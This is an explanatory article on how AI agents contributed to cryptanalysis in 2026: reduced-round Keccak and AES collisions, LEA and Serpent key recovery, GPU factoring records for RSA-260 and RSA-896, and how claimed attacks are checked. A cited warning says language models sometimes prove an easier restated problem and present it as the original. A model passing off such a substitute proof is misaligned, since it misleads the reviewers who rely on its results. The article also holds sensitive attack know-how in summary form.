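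| Keccak, 1,600-bit state, 5 rounds | Collision, equal lengths, under 1 millisecond | Unequal lengths |
| Keccak, 200-bit state, 2 rounds | Collision, 10 minutes | Needed a round constant of zero |
| Keccak, 200-bit state, 2 rounds | Preimage of 477 bits | 517 bits |
| Keccak, 200-bit state, 3 rounds | Preimage, 2 h 37 min, nonstandard constants | None |
| Keccak, 1,600-bit state, 5 rounds | Preimage, 5 h 35 min, nonstandard constants | None |
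| AES, MMO, free start | Collision, 7 rounds, 9 seconds | 6 rounds |
| AES, MMO, fixed start | Collision, 6 rounds, 2^46 pairs tried | Fewer than 6 rounds |
| AES, DM, free start | Collision, 6 rounds, 5 minutes | 5 rounds |
| AES, DM, fixed start, one block | Collision, 3 rounds, under 3 milliseconds | 3 rounds |
| AES, DM, fixed start, two blocks | Collision, 4 rounds, 3 to 10 minutes | 3 rounds |

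The count of thirteen is a little high, because the three-round DM result only matches earlier work and two of the Keccak preimages fall outside the contest's intended rules. Entrants may attack any consecutive rounds of the real permutation, which has 18 rounds in the 200-bit version. The agents' three-round preimage used constants for rounds 93 to 95, which come from continuing the round-constant formula far past the last real round. Liu and colleagues label both preimages as nonstandard. The Keccak Team paid the prize for the three-round preimage because its rules had been unclear, but left the challenge open. Kölbl has solved the official five-round challenge on the 1,600-bit version.

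The improved six-round attack on the 1,600-bit version takes less than a thousandth of the computation the 2017 attack needed, and a server found one of the collisions in 105 seconds.

The language model cost under $1,000 for all thirteen results, an average of less than $77 each. Liu and colleagues don't say how much the computers that ran the attacks cost. Most of the AES collisions needed only a laptop, but the six-round collision on the 800-bit Keccak and the six-round MMO collision needed clusters. An attack's complexity doesn't include the cost of the language model, because someone who repeats the attack doesn't have to discover it again.

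### LEA, Serpent and three smaller gains

Besides the main attacks, Anthropic reported two practical attacks by Mythos Preview that recover the key of a weakened cipher. One is on 13 rounds of LEA, a South Korean cipher for small devices that has 24 rounds with a 128-bit key. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages, which take up at most 17 gigabytes, and runs in less than an hour on a modern desktop computer.

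The other attack recovers the full key of six-round Serpent-128. Published attacks needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions. Serpent has 32 rounds, so this result is much further from the full cipher than the first attack is.

Anthropic is more confident in the LEA attack than in its AES attack because its researchers can pick a random key and watch the program recover it. However, some LEA keys are harder to recover than others, and Anthropic was still studying how this affects the attack. A few successful tests aren't enough to determine this, because even if only three keys in four were vulnerable, a test of ten random keys would still recover all ten about one time in 18.

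Anyone can verify a colliding pair, but a recovered key is convincing evidence of an attack only if the attacker didn't know the key beforehand. To rule that out, someone else has to choose the key or run the program.

Anthropic also found ways to improve attacks on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1, each by less than a factor of ten. Salsa20 is the predecessor of ChaCha, and SHA-1 was broken years ago. Poseidon is a hash function for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026) describes the public cryptanalysis program that the Ethereum Foundation has already been running on it.

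An attack that took 2^100 operations would still take about 2^96.7 after a tenfold improvement. Small gains are also easy to miscalculate, because one overlooked source of extra work can cancel them.

In July, Anthropic said it planned to publish the full LEA results and hoped to release details of the others soon. As of early December 2026, no full paper on any of the five appears to be available. Without the full LEA results, it is hard to tell how that attack saves so much data or whether its method could be useful against other ciphers.

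### Where the ladder stops

Liu and colleagues argue that a witness for one version makes theory about the next version trustworthy. This is true of the parts that carry over, such as a count of free message bits, but the witness doesn't test the added round, where attacks often fail.

The six-round Keccak attack, for example, uses three rounds to create symmetry and covers three more before the symmetry disappears. Adding a seventh round at the start would bring in many more nonlinear equations. Adding it at the end would let the asymmetry spread further, and the hash could then probably take nearly all its 2^160 values, leaving the attacker with no advantage. The Keccak Team points out that none of the recent solutions goes beyond six rounds, which people first reached in 2017.

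The agents sometimes used solvers to prove that an approach couldn't go further. Liu and colleagues report such proofs for eight rounds of AES in free-start MMO mode and for seven rounds with a fixed start. The seven-round proof must cover only a narrow class of attacks, because the paper also cites a theoretical attack by Chen and colleagues that breaks the same version in 2^60 time and memory.

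Counting rounds also gives only a rough idea of how close an attack is to the real algorithm. The AES collision covers a larger share of the rounds (seven of 10) than the LEA attack (13 of 24), but the LEA attack recovers a secret key, while the AES collision lets the attacker choose everything. The Keccak challenges have a smaller capacity than the standard as well as fewer rounds. Their capacity is 160 bits, while SHA3-256 has 512, because the capacity of the fixed-length SHA-3 functions is twice the length of the hash (Song, 2021, *Cryptanalysis of Keccak*).

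The best collision attack reaches six rounds, well short of the 24 in SHA-3. The margin is smaller for TurboSHAKE, a faster variant with 12 rounds that the Keccak Team published as an internet specification in October 2025. The team cites the six-round limit as part of its case that 12 rounds are enough. A seven-round collision wouldn't break TurboSHAKE, but it would weaken that case.

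## Carrying out a known attack at record size: factoring RSA numbers

An old attack can also become more dangerous without new mathematics, if someone finds a way to run it with fewer resources. This happened to RSA in September 2026, when two people working with AI agents set two factoring records in 16 days. They used the number field sieve, a method from around 1990, for both.

### Why factoring breaks RSA

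RSA is a public-key scheme for encryption and signatures. Its public key consists of an exponent and a number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. Suppose *p* = 5 and *q* = 13, so *N* = 65, and the public exponent is 5. To encrypt the message 2, the sender computes 2^5 = 32. (If the result were 65 or more, the sender would keep only the remainder after division by 65.) The receiver raises 32 to a secret exponent, 29, and divides by 65. The remainder is 2, the original message.

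The secret exponent, 29, works because 5 × 29 = 145 is one more than a multiple of (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 48. Anyone who factors *N* into *p* and *q* can calculate 48 and then 29 almost instantly, and so has the secret key.

The obvious way to factor a number is to try dividing it by every smaller prime. Lawrence notes in *quadratic sieve* that this takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps for an *n*-bit number, or 2^448 for an 896-bit number.

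### The number field sieve on a small number

The sieve looks for two numbers, *x* and *y*, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by *N*. Then *N* divides *x*² − *y*², which equals (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y*). If *N* divides neither bracket, each bracket shares a factor with *N* that is easy to extract. For *N* = 65, *x* = 23 and *y* = 3 work, because their squares, 529 and 9, both leave a remainder of 9. The brackets are 20, which shares the factor 5 with 65, and 26, which shares the factor 13.

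For a large *N*, nobody can find such a pair directly, so the sieve assembles one from many small pieces in four stages.

The first stage is to choose two polynomials whose values at the same whole number are both multiples of *N*. For *N* = 65, *x* − 8 and *x*² + 1 work, because at *x* = 8 they equal 0 and 65. The second polynomial is zero at *i*, the square root of −1. The number 8 behaves like *i* when only remainders after division by 65 matter, because 8² = 64 has the same remainder as −1. If 8 replaces *i* in an equation between numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, the two sides therefore differ by a multiple of 65, which may be zero.

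The second stage, sieving, searches for pairs (*a*, *b*) for which both *a* + 8*b* and *a*² + *b*² have only small prime factors. (The second number largely determines how *a* + *bi* itself factors.) Each such pair is called a relation. The program finds them by marking the multiples of each small prime, which is much faster than factoring every candidate separately. Here are three relations for 65:

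| *a* | *b* | *a* + 8*b* | *a*² + *b*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| −2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| −7 | 1 | 1 | 50 |

The third stage uses linear algebra to select relations that multiply to a square on both sides. A number is a square if each of its prime factors occurs an even number of times, so the program records only whether each count is odd or even, as a one or a zero in a matrix. It then looks for rows that add up to an even number in every column. In the table, the first and third rows give 9 × 1 = 9 and 2 × 50 = 100, both squares. The second row can't be used because no other row supplies a 2 to pair with the 2 in 6.

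The last stage takes the square roots. The selected rows stand for 1 + *i* and −7 + *i*, whose product, −8 − 6*i*, is the square of −1 + 3*i*. Replacing *i* with 8 gives 23. The square root of 9 on the other side is 3, and these are the two numbers that factored 65. (In general, *a*² + *b*² can multiply to a square when the product of the *a* + *bi* isn't one, so real programs make extra checks.)

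Record computations use a polynomial of degree five or six instead of *x*² + 1. A good polynomial is worth a long search because it produces smaller numbers, which are more likely to have only small factors.

### Two records in 16 days

The targets come from a list of challenge numbers that the company RSA Security published in 1991. Some are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits, so RSA-260 has 260 digits (862 bits) while RSA-896 has 270 digits (896 bits).

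On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260 on X. Anyone could check the factor with one division, but it did not show how he had found it. Lu credited "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had seemingly used no AI, and suggested that he might have tried primes at random. That would have been hopeless, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits.

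Lu published a technical description six days later. According to kjfriedo's summary, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu ran the number field sieve with the open-source program CADO-NFS and moved the heavy computation to graphics processors (GPUs). Sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct. The resulting matrix had 656 million rows and 98.4 billion nonzero entries, about 150 per row.

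The second record came from Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who also co-wrote the HAWK paper. In *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), he gives both prime factors and says he factored the number "with Claude" on 19 September. A longer version of his post, summarized in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), reports that the computation took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs and used about 30 GPU-years. That is an average of roughly 1,100 GPUs.

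The previous record was RSA-250, which a team factored in about 2,700 core-years, measured on a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processor (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). The same team had factored RSA-240 a few months earlier in 900 core-years (Schneier, 2019, *RSA-240 Factored*).

| Number | Bits | Factored | Computing time | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 | 2019 | 900 core-years | Not given |
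| RSA-250 | 829 | 2020 | 2,700 core-years | A few months |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years | About two weeks |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | About 30 GPU-years | Ten days |

Factoring RSA-896 was a fairly small step from factoring RSA-270, another challenge number, which is only one bit shorter. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) lists RSA-270 as factored in 2026 too.

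### What the agents contributed

Lu used Devin, Cognition's own coding agent. Kjfriedo writes that Devin agents helped write and optimize the GPU code, tune the sieve's parameters and organize the computation. It's unclear from the summary which optimizations the agents came up with or how much of the code Lu wrote. Lu had done this kind of work before, finding a factor of a 25-million-digit number in 2019.

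Claude's role in the second record was similar. It adapted CADO-NFS to run on GPUs and managed the computation as low-priority jobs that ran when Anthropic's machines had spare capacity. Technews compares this work to glue because it joined existing software to existing hardware. Much of the division of labor is undocumented. The public accounts omit the version of Claude, the type of GPU, how many hours Weis spent, how often he had to step in, and what the model itself cost to run.

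In both cases, the agents started from a mature program, CADO-NFS. *Large-scale computations for PKC* (Thomé, 2024) describes it as about 275,000 lines of code, begun in 2007 by three main authors with many contributors. Thomé is one of the three and helped factor RSA-250. The team put the data from its earlier records online so that others could reproduce those records.

This made the task quite different from CryptanalysisBench, where agents often knew the right attack but couldn't turn it into a working program within two hours. An agent that moves a program to new hardware can run the old version on the same input and compare the results. It can also check each relation by multiplying out the factors. Much can still go wrong in a long computation, but the agent can detect errors in the sieving code before it has the final answer.

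### Code, hardware or money

Neither record used a better algorithm. Lu presents his record as performance engineering, and Weis says his run did not meaningfully speed up the number field sieve.

Thomé expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250, which would be 8,100 core-years on the 2020 hardware. Lu needed 13.5 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 of the older processor cores. The formula for the sieve's running time, described below, gives about 18,000 core-years for RSA-896. Weis needed 30 GPU-years, which is also about 600 cores per GPU. If the GPUs were similar, the two programs were about equally efficient.

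The saving in money was much smaller, because a GPU costs far more than one processor core. Lu estimates that his computation was worth about $414,000, at $3.50 per GPU-hour, and that it cut the practical cost of sieving roughly tenfold compared with the best publicly known methods. That reduction reflects both better code and newer hardware, and separating their effects would require running the old program on a current processor.

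At Lu's price, the RSA-896 computation would have cost about $920,000. Both men could use spare capacity at companies with large GPU clusters, so the extra expense, including electricity, was probably far lower. Academic groups rarely have that much idle hardware.

Sieving suits spare machines because it divides into independent jobs, and an interrupted job can run again later. Sieving took 3,813 of Lu's roughly 4,900 GPU-days, and choosing the polynomials took 643. The linear algebra took only 467, but it is harder to spread across machines because they must repeatedly multiply by the same enormous matrix and exchange results after each step.

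The idea of sieving on GPUs wasn't new either. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* describes a program that factored a 512-bit challenge number in July 2026 on 64 H100 GPUs, using the older and simpler quadratic sieve. For six years after RSA-250, no one publicly factored a larger RSA number. Then two people did so within weeks of each other, each with a GPU version of the same program. Weis's ten-day run must have begun around the day Lu published his description, so Claude had probably done most of its programming before then. The timing suggests that agents had removed much of the labor that had made such attempts difficult. But GPU clusters had also grown much larger since 2020, and nobody has reported how long either project would have taken without an agent.

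### The distance to 2048-bit keys

Most RSA keys in use today have at least 2,048 bits. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Quantum Woof*, give the standard formula for the sieve's running time:

exp(((64/9)^(1/3) + o(1)) *n*^(1/3) (log *n*)^(2/3)).

Here *n* is the natural logarithm of the number being factored, which is about 0.69 times the number's length in bits. The o(1) term is a correction that shrinks towards zero as the numbers grow. Its value at practical sizes is unknown, so the formula is better for comparing two sizes than for predicting a running time.

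Without the correction, the formula predicts that RSA-250 takes 2.7 times as much work as RSA-240, and the measured ratio was 3. For RSA-896 relative to RSA-260, it predicts a ratio of 2.6, while the reported GPU-years give 2.2. The formula therefore works fairly well for small increases in the size of the number.

The step from 896 to 2,048 bits is much larger. The length slightly more than doubles, but the exponent rises from 56.7 to 81.0, so the estimated work grows by a factor of exp(24.3), or about 3.5 × 10^10. *Is RSA broken?* gives the same figure. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook uses different equations and estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 2^34, or 1.7 × 10^10, times harder to factor than RSA-260. The formula above gives about 9 × 10^10 for that comparison, so such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of five.

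An error of that size makes no practical difference. At the efficiency of Weis's run, a 2,048-bit key would take about 10^12 GPU-years, so a million GPUs would need a million years. Another tenfold improvement in the code would only reduce that to 100,000 years.

By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896. That would take about 900 GPU-years, or a little over five months on 2,048 GPUs, and cost about $28 million at Lu's price. The real figure could well be higher, especially if the larger matrix causes trouble. Still, Weis has good grounds to conclude that many organizations with a data center full of GPUs could now break a 1,024-bit key, which old devices and certificates may still depend on.

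This kind of information is the main practical value of factoring records. Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, says in UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* that regular records are needed to update recommended key sizes.

### When the method itself improves

Better engineering mostly reduces the computation needed to factor keys of every size by a similar proportion. A new method can change how much harder larger keys are to break, or avoid factoring altogether. Later in September, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported a way to forge signatures without factoring the key. The attack is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

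AI agents have since contributed to this side of the work too. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge 1,024-bit RSA signatures and factor keys of that size with fewer resources. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. These results are better evidence of mathematical ability than the September records, although the records required far more computation.

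On 25 November, Google published a proof by its multi-agent system Cogentic that an algorithm with no random choices can factor any number in a time whose exponent grows roughly with the cube root of the number's length. The previous best proven result, from 1992, had a square root in place of the cube root, according to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026). The number field sieve already achieves the cube root in practice, but estimates of its running time rest on unproven assumptions about how often numbers have only small factors. Cogentic's proof removes the need for such assumptions, but it does not make any RSA key easier to factor.

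## Checking a claimed attack

Most claimed attacks are harder to check than a factor of an RSA number, and language models make this harder still because they can describe a wrong attack as fluently as a correct one. Cryptographers can run the attack on new keys, test its parts at a small scale, recalculate how much computation it needs, prove it in a formal system, or have experts read it. These checks are listed roughly from hardest to easiest to fool, and each can miss something.

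### Running the attack on new keys

HAWK's official software not only accepted the signatures that Straznickas and Weis made with their recovered HAWK-256 keys, but had also generated the keys they attacked. The test therefore doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's researchers understood HAWK correctly. (For smaller sizes, they wrote their own key generator.)

A successful run at one key size proves less about other sizes. The program uses faster methods than the paper's main theorem, so it could recover HAWK-256 keys even if the theorem contained a mistake. Straznickas and Weis therefore tested the supporting lemmas separately, by exact computation on random keys with lists of up to 32 numbers. With 32 numbers, for example, the lattice containing the hidden symmetry should have exactly 34 shortest vectors, and the test script counts them all.

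### Testing the parts at a small size

If an attack is too slow or complicated to run in full, researchers may still be able to test its parts. This is how Saarinen found the flaw in the "Guessing Game", the claimed polynomial-time attack on HAWK by Nelson and colleagues.

That attack keeps randomizing the public key until it reaches an easy case. A case is easy only if a certain ideal is principal. An ideal is a set of numbers closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the number system, and it is principal if it consists of the multiples of a single number. Ideals fall into classes, and the principal ones make up only one class. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the chance of getting a principal ideal would be roughly inversely proportional to the key size, so doubling the size would about halve the chance.

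Saarinen counted the classes and typically found 242 at size 8 and 87,330 at size 16, about 360 times as many. If the ideals are spread fairly evenly over the classes, the chance of success falls by a similar factor. His direct trials succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts at size 8 and in none of 51 at size 16. The class counts are much stronger evidence than those 51 failures, which would happen more than 80% of the time even if the chance of success had only halved.

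Nelson and colleagues posted their claim on 25 June 2026. On 30 June, after discussions with Saarinen and the cryptographer Daniel Apon, they acknowledged that they had left some ideals out of a count and that the attack didn't appear to run in polynomial time. Independent experiments supported their other three assumptions.

Results at two small sizes can't show how a quantity grows in general, so Saarinen added a machine-checked argument that, under explicit assumptions, the running time grows faster than any polynomial.

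### Recalculating the computation

An attack can find the right key and still be no improvement if someone has miscounted the work it takes. Part of checking the count is simple arithmetic. For HAWK-512, Straznickas and Weis estimate 2^86 gates per search and at most 2^21.9 searches. Multiplying these gives at most 2^107.9 gates, which is consistent with their published total of 2^108.

Work left out of an estimate is easy to miss. The estimate for the new attack on HAWK omits memory access and a factor of about 32 for running the sieve in progressively larger dimensions. HAWK's designers omitted the same items from their estimate for the old attack, so the comparison between the two attacks is more reliable than either total.

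Nasr and Carlini timed the main steps of their AES attack, which let them catch any hidden work inside each step. They couldn't measure random lookups in a table of 2^89 blocks, because no one can build a table that large.

### Proving it in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A Lean proof can cover all key sizes at once, which no experiment can do. For the AES attack, Nasr and Carlini had to show that the right key always produces a matching fingerprint and that wrong keys rarely do. The second claim was harder to show, so they proved it in Lean and also checked every case in some small examples.

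Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in every stable version through 4.33.1. The bogus proof fits in a screenshot, while Anthropic's genuine formal proof of the theorem takes 13 million lines. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

A more common danger is a correct proof of the wrong statement. Suppose an attack on the toy cipher from the beginning, with the secret key *a* = 3 and *b* = 7, obtains the encryptions of 1 and 2. Someone could prove in Lean that the attack always returns a key that fits both encryptions. But *a* = 4 and *b* = 0 also fits both, so an attack that returned this key would satisfy the theorem, even though this key encrypts the message 0 to 4 and the secret key encrypts it to 6. The theorem should have required the attack to return the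 secret key.

The System Safety mailing list's *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem as an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent.

A false assumption can cause the same problem. Lean could accept a valid proof that the Guessing Game runs in polynomial time whenever its four assumptions hold, but we would learn nothing about HAWK from it, because one of the assumptions is false.

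An expert still has to read the definitions, the assumptions and the final statement, but this is usually far less work than reading the proof. Saarinen says the full versions of some conference papers are now 80 pages long, including 50 pages of proofs that reviewers don't have to read. He expects conferences to start requiring machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a paper's main contribution.

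### Human time as the bottleneck

The AES attack shows how much expert reading can be necessary even with these other checks. Mythos Preview found the attack in about a week. Anthropic says its researchers then spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to validate it and preparing the paper. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* attributes those hours to Nasr and Carlini. Anthropic also says two researchers took nearly a month to become confident in the method. That is consistent with several hundred hours, since two people working 40 hours a week for four weeks would put in 320.

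A specialist would probably have needed less time than Nasr and Carlini, who had to learn the subject as they went. But specialists are scarce, and the contrast with the HAWK attack is still large, because the agents' 60 hours on that attack included checking it.

Matthew Green argues on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that verification is now the bottleneck. An unreleased model has given him surprising answers to questions that had interested him for years, but he says models are even better at producing results that only look real. A working key-recovery program is enough to confirm an attack, but a theoretical speed-up needs either a formal proof, whose statement an expert must check, or a long expert review. He expects the difficulty of verification to slow progress for a while on attacks that fall short of a full break.

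The Guessing Game is partial evidence against him, because coding agents helped Saarinen find its flaw within days. AI can therefore speed up checking as well as discovery, though here an experienced cryptographer was directing it.

Liu and colleagues try to avoid the bottleneck by publishing witnesses on weakened versions of the algorithms, 25 in total for their thirteen results. People can then spend their time working out why an attack succeeds instead of looking for mistakes in the algebra.

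Accepting only results with a witness would make sense as a filter for unsolicited AI-generated claims, but it would be a bad rule for the whole field. Cryptographers would have to reject the new attack on seven-round AES and the 2013 attack it improves. They would also have to reject the estimates for HAWK-512, which persuaded the designers to withdraw a scheme that nobody could yet break at that size, and proofs that an attack can't work. Liu and colleagues don't propose such a strict rule, and they also want theory about larger versions.

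### Chen's quantum algorithm

Nobody can produce a witness for a quantum attack either, because no existing quantum computer is large enough to run the attack. In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that he claimed could solve certain lattice problems in polynomial time. Cryptography Engineering's *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm* noted that the algorithm didn't immediately apply to Kyber or Dilithium, the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but that someone might improve it.

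Eight days after posting the paper, Chen announced that its ninth step had a bug he couldn't fix. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had each found the bug independently. Without that step, the paper's claim of a polynomial-time algorithm for learning with errors did not hold.

A later attempt at a similar algorithm also failed. *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing* (Apon, 2025) reported that the first version of that attempt needed to know the answer to compute it. Small experiments can easily miss this kind of mistake if the person running them chooses the secret and passes it to the program.

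### The false alarm of August 2026

*A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) made a broader claim in early August 2026. The claim was hard to ignore because Daniel Simon, of Amazon Web Services, had devised a quantum algorithm in 1994 that helped inspire Shor's algorithm, which would break RSA. Earlier work had shown that a fast solution to the dihedral coset problem would also solve important lattice problems, including forms of learning with errors.

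The problem is to find a hidden number *s*. Each sample is a quantum state that combines two numbers, *x* and *x* + *s*, with a new random *x* every time. Measuring the state gives only one of the two, which looks random. Solvers instead convert each sample into a known random number, called its label, and a quantum bit whose phase is an angle that depends on the label and *s*.

Suppose numbers wrap around at 16. A sample with label *k* has a phase of *ks*/16 of a full turn. The label 8 is ideal, because the phase is half a turn if *s* is odd and zero if *s* is even. Most labels are less convenient, so a solver has to combine samples. Simon claimed to have found a fast way to do this.

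*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how several experts, including Simon, examined his proof together on a Discord server and found gaps in two of its lemmas within days. Lemma 3 treated certain quantities as independent when they weren't. The proof of Lemma 4 replaced a sum that could be negative with a quantity that couldn't, so it would have missed a case in which the algorithm always returns the wrong bit.

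Simon revised the paper, and those gaps might have been repairable. On 15 August, however, *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* (Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, 2026) proved that the algorithm itself couldn't work. The algorithm effectively uses only the leading third of each label's bits. The small example shows roughly why that isn't enough. Someone who knows only the first two of a label's four bits can't distinguish 8 from 9, 10 or 11. If *s* = 5, those labels give phases of 8, 13, 2 and 7 sixteenths of a turn. These phases are scattered around the circle, so the phase no longer shows whether *s* is odd.

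Gupte and colleagues released Lean code for their proof. Bernstein (2026) summarized it as showing that the ratio of the algorithm's running time to its chance of success is at least 2^(*n*/9), where *n* is the size of the problem. For large *n*, an algorithm with that ratio is slower than a quantum algorithm that Greg Kuperberg published in 2005.

Two days later, Guo and Yang (2026), in *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm*, gave rigorous versions of four of Simon's lemmas, but pointed out that these don't prove that the algorithm is correct. Simon posted another revision in October. As of 11 October, Gupte and colleagues had not withdrawn their refutation.

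### What AI did in August

Neither Simon's abstract nor Ivezic's detailed account credits AI with any part of Simon's algorithm, although *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, covers his claim alongside new AI results on lattices. The error appears to have been human, like those of Chen and of Nelson and colleagues.

AI helped people look for the flaws. Elena Kirshanova, who co-wrote one of the papers that Simon's argument relied on, said an AI-assisted analysis may have found a bug in Lemma 4. Apon wrote a paper on the gap in Lemma 3 and listed "Mr. Claude" and "Mrs. GPT" as co-authors, evidently as a joke. Michael David Gardiner circulated another note, which he drafted with AI assistance. It is less clear whether AI contributed to the decisive proof. The abstract by Gupte and colleagues doesn't mention it, though Ragavan had used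 OpenAI's Codex to write a different Lean proof in July.

Agreement between experts could be less informative if they use AI to check an attack. Ivezic's *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* (2026) argues that two reviewers who rely on the same model may both miss the flaws it misses. If each reviewer misses one serious flaw in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same flaw one time in 100. If they miss the same flaws because they trust the same model, the second review won't catch anything the first one missed.

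Ivezic's main example comes from July, when two teams posted the same construction in quantum cryptography just over three hours apart. They had worked separately and in very different ways, but both had used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The example shows that different prompts and harnesses don't guarantee different ideas. Ivezic acknowledges that both teams reached a correct answer, so the case doesn't show that they would have made the same mistake.

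He recommends following the example of Gardiner, whose note ends by listing who found each point and how thoroughly anyone had checked it. Gardiner described his own main contribution as "Checked carefully, but not adversarially and not by a second person".

### Pressure on reviewers

Prominent claims have received fairly quick verdicts.

| Claim | Main evidence for the verdict | Time to a verdict |
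|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | Working code and an independent check | About five hours |
| Guessing Game | Small experiments | Five days |
| Chen's algorithm | Expert reading | Eight days |
| Simon's algorithm | A proof that it can't work, with Lean code | 12 days |
| Seven-round AES attack | Proofs, timings and small tests | Nearly a month, before publication |

The first four times measure the time elapsed since the public posting, not hours of work. The time for HAWK comes from Qtonic Quantum. These claims also attracted leading specialists, who put other work aside. An ordinary paper has to wait for volunteer reviewers, and AI has increased the number of papers waiting.

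In October 2025, the board of the IACR, the association that runs the main cryptography conferences and the ePrint archive, heard that editors had rejected half of the latest round of ePrint submissions because AI had produced them (IACR, 2025). The board also heard that such papers were getting harder to recognize at a glance. The minutes of the meeting are some of the best evidence of this pressure, although they don't give the number of submissions and one round may not be typical. The meeting took place nine months before Anthropic announced its attacks.

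The board discussed requiring authors to disclose substantial AI use, asking newcomers for an endorsement, and creating a separate section for AI-generated papers. Members thought reviewers could use AI to summarize papers or polish their reports, but that people should still read the papers critically and make the decisions. They warned against uploading confidential submissions to outside services. The board concluded that a policy should hold human authors accountable, because it is easier to enforce quality standards than to prove where a text came from.

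Other archives face the same problem. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and mathematics, may suspend authors for a year if a paper contains clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references that don't exist.

These rules target careless papers, but competent ones may become the larger burden. A cryptographer commenting on Green's post expects large numbers of polished papers that combine known protocols and prove the result secure. Each may be correct and even useful, but someone has to review it. Anthropic makes a similar prediction, comparing academic cryptography to software security, where people already struggle to process all the bugs that language models find.

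The IACR also has to decide how much access to ePrint to give AI crawlers. Most board members were uncomfortable with opening it to them, partly because models trained on its papers might produce submissions that are even harder to recognize. But restricting access also makes it harder for researchers to use an agent to survey recent work, so the board set up a committee to study the question.

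## Judging results that apply only to enormous keys

A proof that an attack is asymptotically faster shows that it is faster for large enough keys, but often doesn't show how large they must be. Even a correct proof may therefore have no effect on any key in use. In the autumn of 2026, AI models produced two asymptotic results of great theoretical importance. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are. The other was a quantum algorithm for the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Someone has to put numbers into the formulas to find out what either result means for real keys.

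### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a simple form of the problem that SAT solvers work on. Each condition involves at most three true-or-false variables. Three variables *x*, *y* and *z* have eight possible assignments. The condition "at least one of *x*, *y* and *z* is true" rules out one of them, and "at least one of *x*, *y* and *z* is false" rules out another, so six assignments satisfy both.

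With *n* variables there are 2^*n* assignments. Better methods than trying them all had reduced the exponent, but only to a fixed fraction of *n*. The hypothesis was that no algorithm could solve every 3-SAT problem in subexponential time, where the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, however small, as *n* grows.

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had found such an algorithm. Popular AI reports in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) that the algorithm counts the assignments that satisfy a formula, makes no random choices and needs only modest memory. A count above zero means the formula has a solution, so the algorithm also solves 3-SAT. Самойлова (2026) reports in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that Anthropic's models independently refuted the hypothesis.

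OpenAI's paper gives the exponent as a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*, which still refutes the hypothesis. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound.

Suppose the unknown constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2. For *n* = 2^64, log *n* is 64 and log log *n* is 6, so the exponent in OpenAI's paper is 6/8, or 75%, of *n*. For *n* = 2^1024 it is 31%, and it doesn't fall below 1% until *n* reaches about 2^5,000,000. The bound proved in Lean is no better than 2^*n* until *n* passes 2^65,536.

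The algorithm itself starts to save work only at even larger sizes. Szeider used the parameters and tests in OpenAI's paper to calculate the size at which it stops being an exhaustive search, which the paper doesn't give. The version in the main text tries every assignment whenever there are fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A better version in an appendix still tries every assignment for formulas with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions). That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could store a formula on which the algorithm saves time.

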